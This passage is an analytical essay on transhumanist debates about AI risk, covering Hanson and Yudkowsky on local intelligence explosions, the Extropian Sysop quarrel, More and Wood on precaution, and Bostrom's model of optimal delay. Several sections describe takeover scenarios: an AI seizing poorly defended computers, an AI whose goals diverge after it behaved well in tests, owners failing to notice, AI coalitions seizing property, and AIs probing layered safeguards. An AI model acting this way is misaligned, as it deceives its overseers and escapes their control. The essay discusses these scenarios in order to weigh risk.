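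Two past jumps are very little evidence for a pattern, and the older figures are rough. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* complained that researchers in this field, including Hanson, seldom deal systematically with how to measure a model's fit to such noisy data.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that past growth came from human brains that all ran at about the same speed, so the trend might not hold once there were minds that think a million times faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) makes the same objection using the example of a bomb. To judge whether a 100-megaton explosion over New York could kill everyone, people would work out what the bomb does rather than check how long economic transitions usually take. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no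 other basis for estimating the speed of change and was appealing only to uncertainty.

Even a perfect forecast of world growth would not show who will do the growing, so Hanson looks at who won earlier transitions. The first living things seem to have eliminated every rival form of life. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage, because outsiders could watch and copy. In *AI Risk Again* he adds that large parts of the world took off together in past transitions, whereas in a local explosion one tiny part would destroy all the rest. His case against a local explosion therefore depends less on the growth figures than on whether rivals can copy an AI project's discoveries.

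### No single place to improve a mind

Hanson set out his view of intelligence most fully in 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. A brain does these tasks with many specialised parts, or modules, which evolution has refined over a very long time. Software also combines modules, and programmers have spent over seventy years building libraries of them.

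People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson explains this without assuming that intelligence is one thing. If every task draws on many modules, two tasks will usually share some, and a person whose shared modules are good will do well on both. The correlation would appear even if the quality of each module varied independently of the rest.

On this view, a system that is much better at nearly everything needs thousands of better modules. Hanson thinks that is far more innovation than a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. He doesn't think a brilliant overall design would solve the problem, because in his years as a researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He also thought that most progress in software had followed from cheaper hardware, which everyone can buy.

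Hanson had already made fun of the opposite view in *The Betterness Explosion*, published in June 2011. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* counts it among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment. In Hanson's parody, someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to make himself better, which helps him improve the theory. He is soon so much better at business, politics and war that he can rule the world, so it matters a great deal that he is nice. Hanson thinks people laugh at this because "better" is just a word for whatever we want more of, and there is no reason to expect a powerful theory of it. He suspects that "intelligence" is the same kind of word.

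One of his readers objected that the comparison was unfair. No single thing makes both a car and a cup of tea better, but something in the brain does produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and it may be possible to improve it. The reader has a point, because Hanson's modules are a hypothesis about how minds work, and his joke about a vague word is not evidence for it.

Hanson's 2014 comparison with industry works better. Suppose people in the year 1000 had heard that something powerful called "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. They might have imagined a blacksmith who invents and forges an industry by himself, then stands in the town square and threatens people with it until they bow down. This is silly because industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and no one person could hold it. Hanson expects superintelligence to look equally spread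 out to people who have lived through its arrival.

Hanson makes one exception, for ems, which are copies of people's brains in software. A copy that almost works is of little use, so the last step to a working em could bring a sudden gain by moving a whole set of human abilities into machines at once. Nobody would have to invent the modules, because they would be copied from the brain.

### Why discoveries spread

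A project that finds an improvement usually has good reasons to sell it. Sales bring in money for further research, and UberTool gives up that money when it keeps its tools to itself. It also has to make most of its other tools without help from specialists elsewhere. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that firms trying to supply themselves with everything tend to do worse than those that buy and sell.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, imagined a firm that alone knew how to make ems cheaply. Every dollar it put into research would earn far more than a rival's dollar, so its lead might keep growing. The economist James Miller, another guest, answered that the rival could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to catch up and make a profit. Shulman replied that borrowing works only while courts can enforce the debt. A firm about to set off an intelligence explosion could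 promise its lenders absurd interest rates, because nobody could make it pay afterwards.

Markets spread inventions in ordinary times because a firm that hoards a discovery loses income and still has to live under the same laws as its rivals. But if its managers believe the discovery will soon put them beyond the reach of law and competition, they lose the usual incentive to sell it. Yudkowsky similarly said he would distrust any company like UberTool that talked to investors about future cash flow, because its founders would not be acting as though they believed in their own plan.

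### How fast would it have to grow?

Hanson challenged Bostrom to explain how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. A simple equation shows how much he was asking Bostrom to explain. The equation and figures here are an illustration and do not come from Hanson.

Suppose that a project starts with a share s of the world's total capability, and that its own capability grows at a rate p while everyone else's grows at a rate w. At the start, the project is s/(1−s) times as strong as the rest of the world. That ratio then grows at the rate p − w, and the project draws level when the ratio reaches 1. The time this takes is

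t = ln((1−s)/s) / (p−w).

A project that starts with one millionth of the world's capability and matches the world four weeks later must double about twenty times in 28 days, or once every 1.4 days on average. The world economy takes 15 years to double, so the project must grow nearly 4,000 times as fast.

Hanson is unimpressed by feedback alone because only the difference between the two growth rates matters. Feedback helps a project overtake the world only if the world cannot use it too. Suppose that AI speeds everyone up, so that the world doubles every four weeks and the project every three. The project would be growing at an unprecedented rate, but would still need more than four and a half years to catch up.

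The starting share also matters. A project that begins with 1 per cent of the world's capability can draw level within a year by doubling about every eight weeks. That would still be extraordinary, but it is far slower than doubling every 1.4 days. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against the small, obscure team that people had in mind in 2008, and weaker against a very large project.

A project might also grow by taking what others have instead of out-inventing them. Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. Hanson's definition allows for theft, but his argument about modules is mostly about innovation. To cover theft, he has to add that other people and their AIs are working on security at the same time.

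### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is that something like a local explosion has already happened. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and their brains still have much the same structure, yet humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees.

He turned this into a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), between two observers who have watched the universe since its beginning and have just noticed the first humans. Believer predicts that these creatures will one day design complex machines within centuries, while evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years. Skeptic replies that nothing of the kind has ever happened, and asks why chimpanzees would fall behind, since they share 95 per cent of their genome with humans and ought to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Skeptic adds that trade should benefit both sides even if chimpanzees are worse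 at everything. Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could offer in return would be worth.

Skeptic says much the same thing Hanson was saying about AI, and turns out to be badly wrong. A small change in design can have enormous effects, and those who miss it may have nothing left to trade.

Hanson accepted the story but explained it differently. Chimpanzees could not copy the human improvement because genes do not pass between species. Among humans, inventions have spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest, which has limited what the first inventor gains. He asked what would stop future inventions from spreading the same way. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, a person could not install a better cortical algorithm. That is a good reason to think AIs in general might leave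 humans behind, but a much weaker reason to think one AI would leave all the others behind. Hanson asked in reply why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Skills accumulate only if animals can pass them on better than they decay, so a small change in brains can determine whether a species accumulates them at all. Vinding (2020) goes further in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He thinks the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. He traces it to symbolic language and to technology that builds on earlier technology, and AI will start with both.

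The human takeover was also slow. By Hanson's figures, our ancestors' population took roughly two million years of hunting and gathering to grow from about 10,000 to 4 million. At first, their better brains gave them little besides faster innovation. An AI could be far quicker because its owners can run more copies of it or give it more hardware, which no ape could do with its brain. But that speed would come from how computers differ from apes, so comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't help us estimate it.

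### Feedback and large insights

Yudkowsky's main argument was that self-improvement would change the structure of the process. He compared history so far to pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, so that a graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed instead depends on how far it has already gone, the graph becomes an exponential curve. Evolution built human brains and human brains built science, but science has hardly begun to rebuild the brain. An AI that can redesign itself would turn this chain into a loop. Yudkowsky expected progress to then be either nearly flat or explosive, depending on whether each improvement led to a large enough further improvement.

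Hanson tried to test this against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement itself matter most, history should have sped up most with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this pattern. Farming and industry raised growth about as sharply as the first humans did, and it is hard to believe that writing caused farming.

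Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. In his example, a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better. It replaces the old kind, but the same number of rabbits feeds fewer wolves, so the better design leads to a smaller population. This is a fair warning about growth figures, but it also leaves Yudkowsky without any measurements for predicting how quickly an AI would improve. He admitted that his theory gave only loose, qualitative conclusions.

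He tried to repair this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that closes the debate book. The report recasts the dispute as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more effort a mind has available for the next round if it spends its effort on making better minds. Yudkowsky's post announcing it, *New report*, lists the evidence he thought relevant, including what the fossils of human ancestors would look like if extra brainpower had brought diminishing returns.

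A toy model illustrates why returns also matter to Hanson's question. Let a mind's ability I grow at the rate Iʳ. If r is below 1, proportional growth slows as ability rises, and a leader's relative advantage shrinks. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the relative advantage stays the same. If r is above 1, proportional growth speeds up and small leads become huge. With r at 2, if a project starts 10 per cent ahead of its only rival, its ability goes to infinity by the time the rival has reached 11 times the rival's starting level. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the model shows how a modest lead could become decisive if neither side can learn from the other.

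The same model counts against a tiny project. If the rest of the world pools its efforts, it has the head start and reaches runaway growth first. Yudkowsky therefore needs to explain why many ordinary minds do not add up to one great one, and the report gives an example. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against "The World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves. The example favors Yudkowsky because the team had to agree on one move at a time, while in research thousands of groups can try different things at once and keep whatever works.

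That leaves the size, or lumpiness, of the discoveries themselves. Yudkowsky thinks a single insight can make a whole range of problems solvable, as calculus did. Hanson thinks AI needs a few big insights and many small ones. He sees intelligence as a collection of imperfectly general tools, and he still held this view in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. A reader of his 2014 post suggested the shipping container as a counterexample, since ships, trucks and ports already existed when world trade reorganised around a metal box.

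The container shows that one idea can transform an industry without thousands of new parts, but it did so over decades, and rival shipping lines adopted it. A local explosion requires a large insight that its owners keep to themselves long enough to use. Laboratories today provide much better evidence on both points than anyone had in 2008.

### The conditions for disaster

By 2023 Hanson's argument had become a list. Chatbots had alarmed many people, and he replied in *AI Risk Again* and in an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*. Panickssery (2023) quotes the essay's passage on foom. Between them, the two pieces say that a disaster of this kind requires all of the following:

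- An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude.
- The project stops everyone else from using it in the meantime.
- The AI can manage the enormous problems of coordination inside its own growing system.
- It acts as an agent with plans of its own, and is not just a tool in someone's hands.
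- Its goals change radically as it grows, although it had behaved well in tests.
- Its owners fail to notice, or notice too late to stop it.

Hanson puts the chance of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent", because it combines many assumptions that past experience makes unlikely. Like the premises of the Scary Idea, though, these conditions are not independent. A reader of Panickssery's post noted that a general ability to improve itself would tend to make an AI's progress sudden, so the first two conditions would tend to occur together. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a superintelligence would find coordination easy, could build a productive economy without trading with ours, and would need only a small modification to become an agent. If that is right, several of the conditions amount to a single assumption.

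Hanson answered this well. He told his critic not to use the AI's superintelligence to explain how it became superintelligent. The AI is still weak during its early growth, when its owners must fail to notice what is happening and its rivals must fail to copy it. The later conditions may well follow once an AI is far ahead of everyone else, but the first few have to hold before then. The requirement that the AI's goals change radically is harder to defend, because an AI whose goals were slightly wrong from the start, and which had learned to behave well in tests, could be dangerous without any change in its goals.

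A bigger difficulty for Hanson is that the list describes only one way AI could lead to disaster. He had polled his Twitter followers about their main fear and interpreted the most popular answer as foom. A commenter on *[Linkpost] What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson, 2023* thought this answer also covered many scenarios in which AI advances slowly and no project grows explosively.

Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Panickssery's post, described a catastrophe that an AI could cause without being superintelligent. In a crisis, a government tells a cyberwarfare AI to reduce an enemy's ability to do harm. Nobody has lost control of the AI in the usual sense, but it follows its orders literally and hacks whatever control systems it can, including those of trains, airports, dams and power plants. Millions die within hours, and the enemy then releases its own AI. Miller thinks this sort of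 catastrophe is much more likely in the next decade or so than a takeover by a superintelligence.

Hanson's own essay describes another possibility, in which a coalition of many AIs and their human allies might decide it was strong enough to seize everyone else's property, and most humans might then die by violence or starve. He calls this a "grabby" revolution, says such revolutions have happened before, and expects laws and the fear of further revolutions to prevent it. His arguments about modules and copied inventions give no reason to think it less likely. If discoveries spread quickly from one AI to the next, the AIs may all overtake humanity at about the same time.

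His growth forecast makes that more pressing. An economy that doubles every few months grows more in ten years than ours has in recorded history, and people would have to keep their laws, property and control over machines intact throughout. Hanson thinks the decade or so of transition beforehand gives enough time to spot problems through ordinary testing. Even if Yudkowsky's fear of a single runaway project is entirely mistaken, that is a lot to expect of ordinary testing.

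## The Extropians: the cost of waiting and the objection to central control

On the Extropians list, Hanson expected the future to arrive too gradually for one project to seize it, and Max More made a similar case in 1998. More and other Extropians have also raised two objections to holding AI back. The first is that people die of ageing every day, and advanced AI might stop that. The second is that Extropians distrust central planning in every other field, and they see no reason to trust it when it is done by a superintelligence that a small group designed, or by governments policing the world's computers under a treaty.

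### More expects a surge

More set out his doubts in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a discussion that Hanson organised. He was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but much less sure that superintelligence would follow almost automatically or that the world would then change within days or weeks.

Max More argued that a faster human-level mind is still a human-level mind. It has to run experiments and wait for results, and its imagination has the same limits as ours. Human researchers can already match one very fast thinker by dividing the work, yet cognitive scientists have not found a way to raise human intelligence to a new level. He thought that enormous gains might take years, decades or even centuries.

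Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

His argument about fast minds works best if there are only a few of them. He accepted that millions working together would make impressively fast progress, and software is easy to copy. His argument about institutions is stronger, but it concerns how soon a superintelligence could transform the economy. A machine might become dangerous well before that, for example by breaking into computer systems people already depend on.

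More has kept to this view. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him calling the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" and predicting a surge that might trail off. In 2025 he began a series on the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. A reader of the August essay observed that US productivity grew by 110 per cent from 1950 to 1985 but by 79 per cent from 1985 to 2020. More appears to have replied, agreeing that growth showed no sign of speeding up but noting that many enthusiasts expect the singularity to break the trend. If they are right, past growth is little evidence for or against a singularity.

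### The Sysop

The list's quarrel over central control began with Yudkowsky's idea of what a Friendly AI might do. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a recollection by someone who heard him present the idea to five people in about 2001, describes a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and stop rogue AIs.

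More's principles rejected rule by experts, so Extropians were bound to object to the Sysop. In March 2000 a member using the name "sayke" compared it to theocracy, doubted that it would be stable "from a monkey point of view" and objected to losing personal control. Yudkowsky answered the theocracy comparison with "How fortunate that the Sysop is not a monkey." On control, he replied that nobody controls their own quarks or neurons anyway, and that "maintaining control" only means using whichever tool is most likely to work.

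That September, in a thread about Yudkowsky's proposal, another member asked whether the Sysop would overrule people for their own good. The member said some people would certainly rebel and asked how a friendly machine would treat them. Someone else told Yudkowsky to prove his claims or stop filling the list with descriptions of how wonderful the Sysop would be. Yudkowsky retorted that he had no duty to convince this critic of anything. An ordinary researcher could reasonably say that, but it was not a reasonable answer from someone proposing a machine that would govern the critic.

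Brian Atkins, co-founder of SIAI, gave the best argument for the Sysop in August 2001. He did not want to spend eternity protecting himself from everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. He argued that a single "Blight", his word for a hostile superintelligence, from a Vinge novel, could wipe everyone out, and that the threat would grow as people became more powerful. He asked what stable state there could be except a Sysop or total death. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford, began his reply with "Stable states are dead states."

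In the 1998 discussion, Alexander Chislenko had hoped for an alternative, a "free-market Society of Mind" in which many agents with different goals coordinate without coercion and keep one another in balance. He warned against "a lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". But Atkins's question still needs an answer, because such a market survives only if its members can stop the worst of them in time.

The list was still arguing about the Sysop in June 2002, when one member told Yudkowsky that he objected less to its rules than to their enforcement. Whatever the nature of the deity, he wrote, "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too, and complained that people kept confusing the Sysop with the basic principles of Friendly AI. He had explained the previous December that the Sysop was "a *prediction*,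 not a *decision*", and that the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed one.

The comparison with physics is poor because, unlike the laws of physics, the Sysop needs a designer, who may get it wrong. Letting the first Friendly superintelligence decide whether one machine should be in charge doesn't help much either, because one machine would still be making that choice for everybody.

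People usually object that central planners know too little and abuse their power. Yudkowsky could answer both objections if the builders succeeded, since a superintelligence might know enough and a Friendly one would not abuse its power. He had no good answer for what would happen if they made a mistake. Voters can remove a bad government and customers can leave a bad company, but nobody could remove a Sysop. By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky himself feared such mistakes more than anything else.

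People with no special fondness for markets made similar complaints. In *SIAI critique*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process, and said that arguing with its supporters reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, then known as collective volition, an improvement, but thought it still took too little account of politics before the singularity. He wanted regulation, and had drafted some at SIAI's request. Hibbard and More agree that a small group should not decide for everybody, but More trusts markets and courts.

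### Is the choice between stopping and hurrying?

In *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* (2023), More applied these ideas to today's AI. He attacked "precautionary regulation", under which nobody may use an invention until someone has proved it safe. He argued that such rules forbid trial and error, so people learn less and miss out on benefits. He prefers his own Proactionary Principle, which is to start with a presumption in favour of the freedom to innovate and then decide how much caution is reasonable.

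The futurist David Wood (2023) replied within weeks in *The rise of AI*, where he accused More of offering only a choice between stopping out of fear and rushing ahead for the benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a place to build a bridge.

Wood also disputed how More had estimated the danger. More had quoted a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of eight things that must all be true for AI to cause a catastrophe: the AI must have real intelligence, be agentic, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying the chances of these eight things gives a small number, as with the premises of the Scary Idea. Wood answered that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, including hacking, design flaws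 and unforeseen interactions between AIs, so one should add the risks instead of multiplying them. If four independent routes to disaster each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 19 per cent.

More answered three days later in a comment under the post. He pointed out that he had proposed a range of measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wanted courts to hold AI companies liable, not exempt them, and he also wanted product recalls and insurance. He conceded more on the arithmetic, writing that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up presenting his list as obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He thought Wood's approach made a lot of sense for the whole range of AI risks, but he had been writing only about the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

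The charge of a false choice is partly unfair, since both men want caution and differ mainly over who should impose it. More fears a central department of AI, which he expects to behave like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission or to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. Wood thinks regulators can do better if they distinguish harm from ruin, letting people make local mistakes and learn from them, and being strict only where a mistake could be global. More answers that one has to look at the incentives of real agencies. That is a good answer for most industries, but it does not deal with ruin, because a court cannot award damages after everyone is dead.

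### The debate of January 2026

More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More debated these questions again on 9 January 2026, in an unmoderated online discussion that Vita-More organised through her Human+ AI Project. On the event page, she accuses Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction. She argues that the story of the paperclip machine assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

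Sandberg defended what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model. Every safeguard has holes, so several are used in a row, each meant to stop most of what gets past the one before. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that he admitted such a defense would eventually fail, but thought the practical question was whether people could build enough layers.

Three safeguards that each stop 90 per cent of failures let through only one in a thousand, provided they fail independently. But a clever AI, unlike an accident, might search for weaknesses. If the same trick defeats all three safeguards, having three is no better than having one. Even at odds of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63 per cent after a thousand attempts. Layered safety has worked well in fields where people survive the failures and repair the layers afterwards.

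Yudkowsky expects good safeguards to fail, not to leave a small risk that he refuses to accept, so Mindplex's description of his position as an "all-or-nothing" demand for perfect safety is slightly misleading. When More asked whether the danger was peculiar to today's language models, Yudkowsky said that any "black box" method, meaning one whose workings nobody can inspect, would lead to much the same result. He remarked that his book's title was not "like it might maybe possibly kill you", and that the four of them disagreed more about facts and predictions than about values. More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but saw no proof in them.

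Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built the technology regardless. In his example, the United States and China agree that nobody may build superhuman AI. They fear AI more than nuclear weapons, so when North Korea defies them, they bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. According to Mindplex, he would count even a conventional war as a success if humanity survived.

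Max More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could really prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be a grave threat. Anders Sandberg was more sympathetic to treaties and said that dull hundred-page documents enormously influence what states do. But he thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while nuclear weapons need huge enrichment plants.

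More's fear and Sandberg's observation are connected. Inspectors could watch a few very large data centres without creating a police state. But as programmers learn to get the same results from less hardware, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers or stop the research that makes this possible. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into better AI algorithms. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky still opposed slowing down. He told a list member who wanted a slower pace to explain why it would reduce the risk, in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had given for why it would increase it. More could now fairly ask Yudkowsky for an equally detailed case for slowing down.

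### The price of a year

Suppose that only people now alive count, and that AI will either end nearly all deaths at once or kill everyone. The United Nations estimates that roughly 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact figure depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Let p be the chance of extinction if AI arrives now, d the share of people who die in a year, and Δ the amount by which a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction. If AI arrives now, a fraction 1 − p of today's people survive on average. If it arrives a year later, the fraction is (1 − d)(1 − p + Δ). Waiting saves lives when

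Δ > d(1 − p) / (1 − d).

| Chance of extinction if AI arrives now | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |

People who die during the delay lose something only if AI would have gone well. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations therefore gives up almost nothing by waiting, while someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should wait a year only if doing so would remove three-quarters of that risk. More's point about ageing is strong for people who already agree with him about the danger, but has almost no force against Yudkowsky.

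The fullest version of the argument comes, unexpectedly, from Nick Bostrom. In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller complained on the IEET site that Bostrom's idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because it treated risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He observes that if nobody builds it, everyone dies anyway, at a rate of 170,000 people a day.

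In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to build it now or never, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

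Few people face that choice, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The best delay in his basic timing model is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless, so the longest waits come in between. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that shrinks by a tenth every year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months.

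That answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent because a constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives people 40 more years of life on average. Real death rates are low in youth and rise with age, and only about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive will die in the coming year. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives more than eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but it is still years rather than months, so Bostrom's case for hurrying is weaker than his figures suggest.

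Bostrom's later models add refinements, such as giving more weight to the near future than the distant future, and he arrives at the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. Developers should therefore move quickly until they have it, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. This plan depends on someone being able to stop at the last moment, and Bostrom admits that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, most of which More would recognise: work might move underground or to less scrupulous countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent or require a system of control that turns totalitarian.

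### Who counts, and what AI would cure

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a comment on the paper, he apparently wrote that he would not defend this as the correct moral view, only as part of a more plausible one. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he showed that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction.

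Suppose that survival would allow just a hundred future lives for each person alive today. Extinction would then mean about a hundred times as many lives lost, while a year's delay would still mean about 60 million. The reduction in risk needed to justify the delay drops from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.007, or roughly one chance in 13,000. But waiting can also endanger those future lives. If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove them, then a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people there are. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish people would accept even more risk.

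In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 attack on Bostrom's paper, Häggström says that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Consent is also a problem for the Extropians, who objected to the Sysop because a few programmers would decide everybody's future. A company that launches a superintelligence would be doing the same.

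The calculation also changes if AI does not cure ageing. Wood puts the share of deaths due to age-related disease at 70 per cent. If AI prevented only the rest, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.23 per cent of the population instead of 0.75 per cent. In Bostrom's simplest model, if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent instead of 97 per cent.

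People might also cure ageing without superintelligence. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, argues that despair about ageing makes people reckless about AI, and that visible progress in the laboratory would make them more patient. His argument is also an appeal for money, because he is executive director of a foundation that tests combinations of treatments on middle-aged mice and hopes to at least double their remaining lifespan. The effects of the four treatments in the foundation's first trial added up but fell short of that goal, and a pilot for a second trial with eight is under way.

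Bostrom's reasoning supports Wood here. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom writes, waiting 50 years for safer AI might lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. But results in mice may not carry over to people, and even in Wood's hopeful timetable, treatments take only five years off people's effective age by 2035.

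More's recent views weaken his own side of the argument. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More doubts whether today's kind of AI will soon produce superintelligence or solve ageing. If he is right, pausing its development for a few years would cause far fewer than 60 million deaths a year. More advises anyone who might not live long enough to choose biostasis, his preferred word for cryonics, which he calls a "Plan A". If it works, people who die during a pause could still benefit from what comes later, provided they have paid to be preserved. Prisco told More that he hadn't signed up because he didn't have the money.

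## AIs as descendants, and humans who merge with machines

Weighing the deaths caused by delay against the deaths AI might cause treats humanity and the machines as two separate parties. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums up the usual fear in what he calls the "second species" argument, that AGIs are scary because they would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He admits that the logic is far from airtight. Some transhumanists reject its premise. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Hanson and Prisco think of intelligent machines as humanity's children, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. Both ideas threaten the AI exception, since nobody asks parents to prove that a child will be harmless before they have it, and a merger would leave no second species to fear.

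### Moravec's mind children

Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that people inherit biological traits through DNA and culture through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He thought culture already held far more information than DNA and changed much faster, but had always needed human bodies to carry it on. A fully intelligent robot would end that dependence. Such machines would learn human skills, share human goals and be shaped by human values, so he called them "the children of our minds".

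Moravec had been blunter in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He predicted that cultural change would sweep the human race away and that its "own artificial progeny" would take its place, but he wrote that this would not be oblivion.

Moravec did expect people to be comfortable on the way. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted robots with human-level reasoning in the 2030s. In his scenario, robots then do all the productive work, and voters tax the robot companies to pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. The robots never get a vote. Each company's controlling program includes something like a whole body of corporate law, so it has no desire to cheat, and the law-abiding companies join forces against any that go rogue.

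Meanwhile, in Moravec's scenario, dangerous research moves into space, where taxes are low. Some of the machines there lose touch with Earth, rewrite themselves without direction from human voters and gradually outgrow their built-in laws. They compete, and a stronger neighbour is likely to eat any that fall behind. Moravec thought humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might routinely be eaten too.

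Moravec calls these machines our "children", but his forecast involves a great deal of control over them. He expected few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can build a robot that enjoys the role. His retired humans are safe because engineers have succeeded, after a period of tuning, in setting the machines' motivations, which Yudkowsky thinks they will probably fail to do. Kinship doesn't protect humans in Moravec's forecast, and they can become prey once the machines' built-in laws lapse.

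### Hanson's case for kinship

Hanson took up Moravec's phrase after chatbots had made human-level AI seem close. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He first widens the word "genes" to cover whatever in a person codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For billions of years that was mostly DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been cultural.

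People who build AIs want them to work among humans, so they give them human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When those AIs help to design better ones, they will tend to pass these on. Hanson concludes that AIs will carry our genes and are therefore our descendants. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones, so he considers fighting AIs a huge evolutionary mistake.

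Hanson compares the fear of AI to a fear of space travel. Someone might want to ban people from leaving Earth because space is bigger and its settlers would one day dominate and perhaps kill the people at home. Hanson says it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but before anyone has left, the settlers are just some of the descendants that people on Earth will have.

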